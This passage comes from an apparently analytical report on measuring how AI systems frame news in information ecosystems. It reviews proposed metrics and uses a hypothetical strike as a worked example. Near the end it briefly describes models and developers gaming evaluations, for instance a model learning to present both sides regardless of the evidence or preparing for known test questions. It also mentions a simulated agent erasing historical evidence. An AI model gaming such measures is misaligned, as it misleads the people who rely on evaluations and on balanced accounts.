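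Researchers' own circumstances could also affect their mood. In the same survey, 34% said they censored themselves on social media out of concern for their careers, and 23% feared losing funding. Harm to the people who study an information ecosystem is arguably harm to the ecosystem, but these problems could make someone pessimistic about the world without any change in what the public reads or believes. IPIE found that experts agree that accuracy and diversity are the core features of a healthy information environment. The survey is better evidence of what a measure should include than of how healthy information environments are.

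### Would a change in AI framing show up?

The existing methods would mostly fail to detect the change if the most popular chatbot in Arvenia began to describe every strike the way Summary B describes the one in Eastmere, accurately but always blaming the union's leaders.

| Method | What it would probably register |
|---|---|
| Media Literacy Index | Nothing, because no indicator covers AI systems or the content of news |
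| Labarre's index | Nothing, unless people noticed the slant and it affected their trust or confidence |
| Science Feedback's samples | Nothing, because they cover posts on platforms and look for misinformation |
| Carnegie's factors | The number of people using the chatbot, but not how it describes strikes |
| Council of Europe's tiers | Possibly a complaint in the civil society questionnaire, if local groups had noticed |

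These gaps are partly deliberate. Wanless and colleagues mostly avoid assessing the substance of what people publish, because judgements about content can be biased and used as political weapons. Their closest measure to framing is how often outlets mention a topic, and they acknowledge that this count may reveal little without context. Their caution is reasonable, given how much the audits of AI models depended on who wrote the reference narrative. But their approach could miss a change in how events are framed in a country if its outlets, topics and audiences stayed the same.

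Labarre's index might even wrongly show a country becoming less vulnerable while chatbots shift people's opinions. If chatbots make the news easier to take in, as GPT-4o's slanted summaries did for history, people may report less confusion, which would lower the country's measured vulnerability.

Standardised scores also cannot show a change that affects every country equally, because each score measures a country's distance from the average (unless the index maker keeps the average from an earlier year). The Media Literacy Index could not show an equal decline in all 41 countries if the institute standardised the data afresh for each edition. Yet one would expect a worldwide change if people everywhere used the same few chatbots.

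The UN's concept covers the problem, but its brief provides no score. The brief warns that people increasingly get information from AI tools without being able to assess it, and its list of risks includes algorithmic biases that limit diversity. *The Media Literacy Index 2026* discusses generative AI as a means of spreading disinformation, but none of its indicators measures this. *AI-amplified democratic backsliding* presents a pilot index that scores countries on how vulnerable they are to AI pushing them towards authoritarianism. One of its five pathways is inequality caused by job losses, so a country's total score could rise without any change in what people read.

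To cover AI-generated text, an index would need repeated samples of what AI systems write about events and some evidence of how that text affects readers. Adding a question about chatbot use to an existing index would not be enough, because use and slant can change independently. The sampling would resemble metrics that researchers have proposed for AI-generated content. The effect on readers would be harder to measure. If a national survey showed a shift as small as the one from GPT-4o's default history summaries, researchers could not easily separate it from the effects of an election or a recession.

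Existing indexes can still help researchers decide which countries to study. Waight and colleagues found a link between press freedom and chatbots' answers about governments, so a low press freedom score is a good reason to audit chatbots in the country's own language, even though the score doesn't measure chatbots.

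## Proposed metrics for information ecosystems that contain AI

Several researchers have proposed measures for an ecosystem in which AI systems produce much of the content. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) offers the most specific list. Emilio Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, is mainly worried about forgery. When fake images, voices and documents are cheap to make, people may believe convincing fakes or stop believing anything, and everyone has to work harder to establish what happened. He calls this extra effort an "epistemic tax" and proposes five measures of it.

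Ferrara defines each measure in a phrase or two and reports no values, so the last two columns of the table are inferences about what each measurement would require.

| Measure | What it counts | Data needed | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity coverage | Share of widely seen media with verifiable provenance (a record of its origin) | View counts and a provenance check for each item | Platforms |
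| Correction latency | Time until a community agrees whether something is authentic, including how far rebuttals spread | Dates of fakes and rebuttals, who saw each, what people believe | Platforms and fact-checkers; beliefs need surveys |
| Manipulation susceptibility | Change in engagement, belief or behaviour after controlled exposure to AI content | Experiments | Researchers, and platforms for behaviour |
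| Verification load | Resources and friction needed to authenticate claims, including the burden on honest people | Staff hours, costs, delays, wrongly rejected documents | Newsrooms, banks, courts, employers |
| Attribution stability | How reliably a system traces content and claims to their sources as adversaries adapt | Repeated tests on items of known origin | AI developers and platforms |

### Authenticity and correction

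Under C2PA, the main provenance standard, a file carries a signed record of who or what made it and how it was edited. These records are optional, and screenshots and most uploads remove them, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). If publishers signed 300 of a country's 1,000 most-viewed items and uploading removed two-thirds of the records, coverage, the share of items that still had a record, would be 10%. Readers couldn't tell from that figure alone whether records were missing because publishers hadn't signed the items or because platforms had removed them.

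High "authenticity coverage" could mislead more seriously, because the name suggests that the covered content is authentic. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) notes that validated provenance does not prove that content is true. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) adds that C2PA was never meant to determine authenticity, and that its advocates have sometimes overstated what it does.

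The closest published figures concern the labels that platforms put on AI content. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such material. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. The audit is narrower than Ferrara's measure, which covers all widely seen media, but it shows that outsiders can test part of the system without the platforms' data.

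Correction latency depends on when a falsehood counts as corrected. Suppose a faked photograph of an Eastmere striker hitting a police officer appears on Monday morning, and the local newspaper exposes it six hours later. By Friday evening, only 40% of the people who saw the photograph have seen the correction. The latency is six hours if it ends when the correction is published, and more than four days if it ends when most of those people have seen it. Ferrara's definition requires a consensus, so the longer figure fits it better.

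Undetected fakes have no latency to measure, so a community that exposes crude fakes within an hour but misses all the convincing ones would get an excellent score. Leaving out communities that never agree would also skew the average, because it would remove the worst failures. A quick consensus can also be wrong, as when people dismiss a genuine photograph as AI-generated.

### Verification and attribution

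A falling verification load can mean that checking has become easier or that less of it happens. For example, a newspaper that fires half of its fact-checkers halves its spending on verification. Counting the burden on honest people helps a little. Ferrara describes employers who, faced with realistic fake receipts, moved from looking at receipts to automated detection. That could save staff time but lead to more genuine expenses being rejected. Ferrara also expects the burden to fall hardest on people without lawyers, specialised tools or verified identities, which an average would hide. Private organisations hold most of the data and have little reason to publish it.

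Researchers could measure attribution stability by releasing items of known origin, checking how many a tool traces correctly, and repeating the test after adversaries have had time to respond. A fall from 90% to 60% would show that the tool has become less reliable. A steady 90% could mean that it is robust or that nobody has tried to evade it. Tracing a chatbot's answer only to the website that supplied the text may also miss the original source, since Chinese state media, for instance, reaches language models partly through reposts on ordinary sites.

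### Manipulation susceptibility in numbers

Manipulation susceptibility is the only one of the five that existing framing experiments can supply. In the history experiment by Shu and colleagues, readers of the liberal-framed summaries averaged 3.67 and readers of the conservative-framed ones 3.36, on a scale from 1 to 5. The gap is

3.67 − 3.36 = 0.31 points, or 0.31 / 4 ≈ 8% of the scale's range.

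This is roughly how far apart two rival groups could push similar readers by giving the same model opposite instructions. For latent bias, the relevant gap is between GPT-4o's default summaries and Wikipedia, and it is much smaller, at 0.10.

The figure varies with the audience. If the conservative text had no effect at all on liberals and moderates, for whom the experiment found no significant shift, the gap is 0.205 for liberals, 0.177 for moderates and 0.190 + 0.173 = 0.363 for conservatives. A population with 20% conservatives and equal numbers of liberals and moderates would average

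0.2 × 0.363 + 0.4 × 0.205 + 0.4 × 0.177 = 0.23.

With 60% conservatives, the average would be 0.29. A country could therefore appear to become about 30% more susceptible because its voters had moved right, although no group had changed how it reacts and no AI system had changed what it writes. (The true gaps are probably somewhat larger, since equal thirds would give an average of 0.25 and the experiment found 0.31.)

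Topic matters at least as much. Both events were obscure, and familiar events would probably produce a smaller gap. In the search experiment, AI summaries on topics such as raw milk produced a gap of 0.76 points on a six-point scale, or 15% of the range. That looks twice as large as the history result, but in standard deviations the two gaps are about 0.5 and 0.4. How different the topics seem therefore depends largely on the unit.

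The figure depends most on exposure. The next table assumes that about 40% of the effect remains after a month, as it did for political conversations with AI.

| Assumption | Gap in points |
|---|---|
| Everyone reads one summary and answers at once | 0.31 |
| Half of the events are too familiar for framing to matter | 0.16 |
| Everyone answers a month later | 0.12 |
| Only one person in ten reads a summary | 0.03 |
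| The three reductions above combined | 0.006 |
| Everyone reads one summary a month for years, each as effective as the first | 0.52 |

The highest figure is more than 80 times the lowest, although all of them are based on the same experiment. A published susceptibility score would therefore mean very little unless the topics, audience and exposure were reported with it.

A low susceptibility score isn't always good either, because someone who ignores all evidence would score zero, and Ferrara himself counts believing nothing as a failure. Warning people that a model favours the other party would improve the score, but when DiGiuseppe and Robison gave people this warning, fewer of them gave up their misconceptions. A fairer test would also show people accurate corrections and report both results, so that a population scores well only if it resists manipulation and accepts the corrections.

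### What a framing-aware set would add

Summary B of the Eastmere strike, which blames the union's leaders, would pass four of the five measures. A chatbot could sign it, which would raise authenticity coverage. It contains no false statements to correct. If each sentence linked to a newspaper report, the summary would be easy to verify and attribute. Manipulation susceptibility could reveal a problem, but only if the researchers tested accurate, slanted texts as well as fakes. Ferrara recognises that AI content can steer interpretation, but the other four measures concern whether content is authentic and how people check it.

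The studies of framing suggest the additional metrics below. Except for the parts credited to a source, these are inferences from the evidence, not published proposals.

The first addition would be a framing rate, measured in a regular sample of AI-written accounts. Alessa and colleagues' sentiment score is a simple version, but an ecosystem measure would also need to record which side each frame favours and compare the AI rate with the rate for human writers. The sample should include news articles as well as chatbot answers, since by one recent estimate AI wrote all or part of about 9% of articles published in the US.

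Another useful measure would be the difference between a model's answers in two languages, such as its Russian and English answers about the same government. Researchers can track whether this difference grows or shrinks without first agreeing on a neutral account. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) propose a related "Political Nutrition Label", which would list a system's leanings and their likely sources, with separate labels for different countries and languages.

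Fisher and colleagues also propose a measure of diversity across all AI systems in use. An ecosystem meets their standard if

Var({Mᵢ(x)}) > k,

where Mᵢ(x) is model i's answer to question x and k is a chosen threshold. Suppose five chatbots' accounts of the Eastmere strike score −0.6, −0.3, 0, 0.3 and 0.6, where −1 wholly favours the union and 1 wholly favours the company. The variance is 0.18 and the average is 0, which looks healthy. But if 90% of people use the last chatbot and the rest are spread evenly over the other four, the average account that people read scores 0.53. The measure therefore needs weights for how many people use each system, and the companies hold those figures. Variance is also an odd goal on its own, because five identical and perfectly fair accounts would have a variance of zero and fail.

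Finally, researchers could use repeated surveys to ask people whom they hold responsible for an event just after they read an AI account of it. This would measure interpretation directly, unlike the other additions and most existing experiments.

### Simulation, long-term studies and observation

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research, 2026) suggests three ways to measure the collective effects of AI systems that gather and produce knowledge with little human input.

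Before releasing an AI system, developers could simulate a social network of AI agents with different patterns of behaviour. In one test, an agent would try to erase the evidence of a historical event, and developers would check whether the other agents notice and restore it. Simulation is fast and harms nobody, but its results depend on how the simulated agents behave, as was also true of the simulations of AI-edited posts.

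Long-term studies of real users avoid that problem, but Marchal and colleagues warn that some effects, such as a loss of reasoning skills, may take years to appear, and that by then the technology may have changed too much for the results to apply. GPT-4o, for example, was already an old model when the history experiment was published.

The third method tracks changes in shared stores of knowledge, such as encyclopedias, after a new AI system is released. It captures real behaviour at full scale but has no comparison group. If Wikipedia's articles on strikes became more one-sided after a chatbot's release, the cause could be the chatbot, a wave of real strikes or a dispute among editors. Releasing the system in some countries months before others would make these causes much easier to separate, but only the developer could arrange that.

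Marchal and colleagues call measuring collective epistemic health an open problem. Their methods produce evidence about particular changes, but someone still has to decide which changes count as damage.

### Judging one system at a time

*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, August 2026) addresses the narrower question of whether a particular user has good grounds to rely on a particular answer. Its framework sets three conditions for systems in high-stakes professional work. The last column applies them to the Eastmere case.

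| Condition | What it requires | How Summary B could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic humility | The system explains the limits of its answer, and keeps doing so when users ask again | It gives one side's account of a dispute as if it were complete |
| Epistemic access | Users can check the evidence, see which assumptions and omissions shape the answer, and challenge it | Readers can't tell that it left out the cancelled meeting |
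| Resistance to epistemic injustice | The system doesn't discount the knowledge or experience of particular people or groups | It relies on company statements and ignores what the strikers said |

Access comes much closer to framing than Ferrara's four measures of authenticity and verification do, because it explicitly covers omissions. Citations alone don't provide access. Karnatak and colleagues discuss an evaluation in which three legal research tools hallucinated in response to between 17% and 33% of queries. Some of those responses cited real sources that did not support the claim, an error that takes a lawyer longer to discover than a citation to a case that doesn't exist.

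Under the framework, each condition has its own threshold, and the scores should not be merged into one. Suppose each threshold is 60, and a system scores 90 for humility, 90 for access and 30 for resistance to injustice. Its average of 70 is above the threshold, although it fails one condition badly. National indexes that add up their indicators can hide failures in the same way.

Karnatak and colleagues state that they have not produced a validated measuring instrument, and automating one would be difficult. They cite a medical test in which a model judge found no harm from omission in 73% of the responses that a physician had rated as harmful. If model judges miss withheld medical advice that often, they may well also miss when a response leaves out that a meeting was cancelled. The framework is also designed for single interactions. Using it to measure an ecosystem would require a representative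 sample of conversations, which AI companies hold and have good privacy reasons not to share.

### Highlighting persuasive wording

*Design Sketches* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes giving people some of this information as they read. It describes a "rhetoric highlighting" tool that would underline persuasive but misleading passages and explain each problem in one line. The tool would first split a text into its explicit and implied claims, then look up cited sources and background. Classifiers would search for problems such as loaded language, selective quotation and buried assumptions. The tool would then estimate how serious each problem is and choose which to show. Writers could use the same system to check their own drafts.

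Forethought estimates the tool's cost for someone who reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences a page. At five model calls per sentence and 1,000 tokens per call, an hour's reading takes three million tokens, which would cost at least $1 and possibly hundreds of dollars at late-2025 prices. Thousands of readers of a popular article could share a single analysis, but a chatbot's answer usually has one reader. The tool would therefore be least affordable for chatbot answers, where latent bias is hardest for outsiders to see.

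Summary B would be a hard test, because the tool would have to find the cancelled meeting in the background material and judge it important. A tool that mainly caught emotional language would leave the summary unmarked, and readers might take the absence of highlights as a sign of balance. Highlighting also adds emphasis, so a tool that marked one side's rhetoric more often would itself be slanted. The proposal is a design, and no experiment has yet tested whether the highlights change what readers conclude.

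### Who decides what is neutral?

Any measure of slant seems to need a neutral point, and Fisher and colleagues argue that there isn't one. A moderate view is still a political position, and saying nothing tends to help the stronger side. But they also argue that neutrality can be a matter of degree, so developers can approximate it. Approximate neutrality is enough for some comparisons. For example, an account of Eastmere that mentions both the cancelled meeting and the rejected offer is more balanced than one that mentions either alone, wherever exact neutrality lies. It isn't enough to settle which of two differently incomplete accounts is closer to neutral. Fisher and colleagues also leave open whether governments, companies or users should decide what goes on their labels.

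*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) assesses neutrality using editorial standards for different types of prompt, which researchers developed from interviews with senior experts. The method gives a verdict of "approximate neutrality" instead of a score, on the grounds that no single number can define neutrality. So far it covers only the US left and right. The standards count a refusal to write from a requested perspective as a failure of neutrality, a rule that suits policy debates better than documented facts. The paper does not claim that its definitions are the best ones.

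Stray and colleagues would let people on opposing sides, rather than a company, decide whether a reply is balanced. The reply with one short paragraph for each side came closest to their standard of balanced approval on 60% of the issues, and no other type of reply came closest on more than 15%. Some people, however, object to hearing the other side at all. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced reply than for one that took their side. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". The study also found that opinions on labour unions hardly follow the liberal–conservative divide, so a left–right scale may score accounts of a strike poorly.

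Marchal and colleagues want the public to help set the thresholds for acceptable systems, but acknowledge that groups have incompatible goals and different standards of evidence. Forethought, which proposes rating the reliability of public figures, suggests letting users choose which sources to trust and marking some claims as controversial. A union member and a manager could then get opposite scores for the same account of Eastmere. Each might find the tool more acceptable, but researchers could no longer use the scores to tell whether the ecosystem as a whole was improving.

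### When the measure becomes the target

Companies or governments that are rewarded for a good score may raise it without improving what it is meant to measure, a problem called Goodhart's law. A platform could raise authenticity coverage by attaching signed records to everything its own AI produces. Marchal and colleagues write that people could use a missing provenance label to cast doubt on genuine content, a tactic that would become more convincing as coverage rose. Fact-checkers could shorten correction latency by choosing fakes that are easy to debunk, and a developer could increase diversity by releasing a deliberately extreme chatbot. A model could learn to give a paragraph to each side of every dispute, even when the evidence clearly favours one side.

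The proposals only partly address the risk that people will game the measures. Ferrara warns that adversaries will adapt to platforms' policies and wants enforcement to keep changing in response to evidence, but he doesn't discuss how such adaptation would affect his own measures. Forethought suggests varying the methods for evaluating AI systems so that developers can't prepare for one test. For its ratings of public figures, it adds counter-metrics, such as a record of who deletes old statements, so that people can't protect their scores by removing their mistakes. Karnatak and colleagues propose separate thresholds, which would prevent a good average from concealing a serious failure, though a developer could still aim for the bare minimum on each.

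If evaluators vary their methods, a change in the score could come from the new test instead of the ecosystem. They could address this by keeping some questions secret and asking them every year, while replacing the rest. They would need to run the secret questions where developers can't log them, which is difficult when the only way to test a commercial chatbot is to send it the questions.
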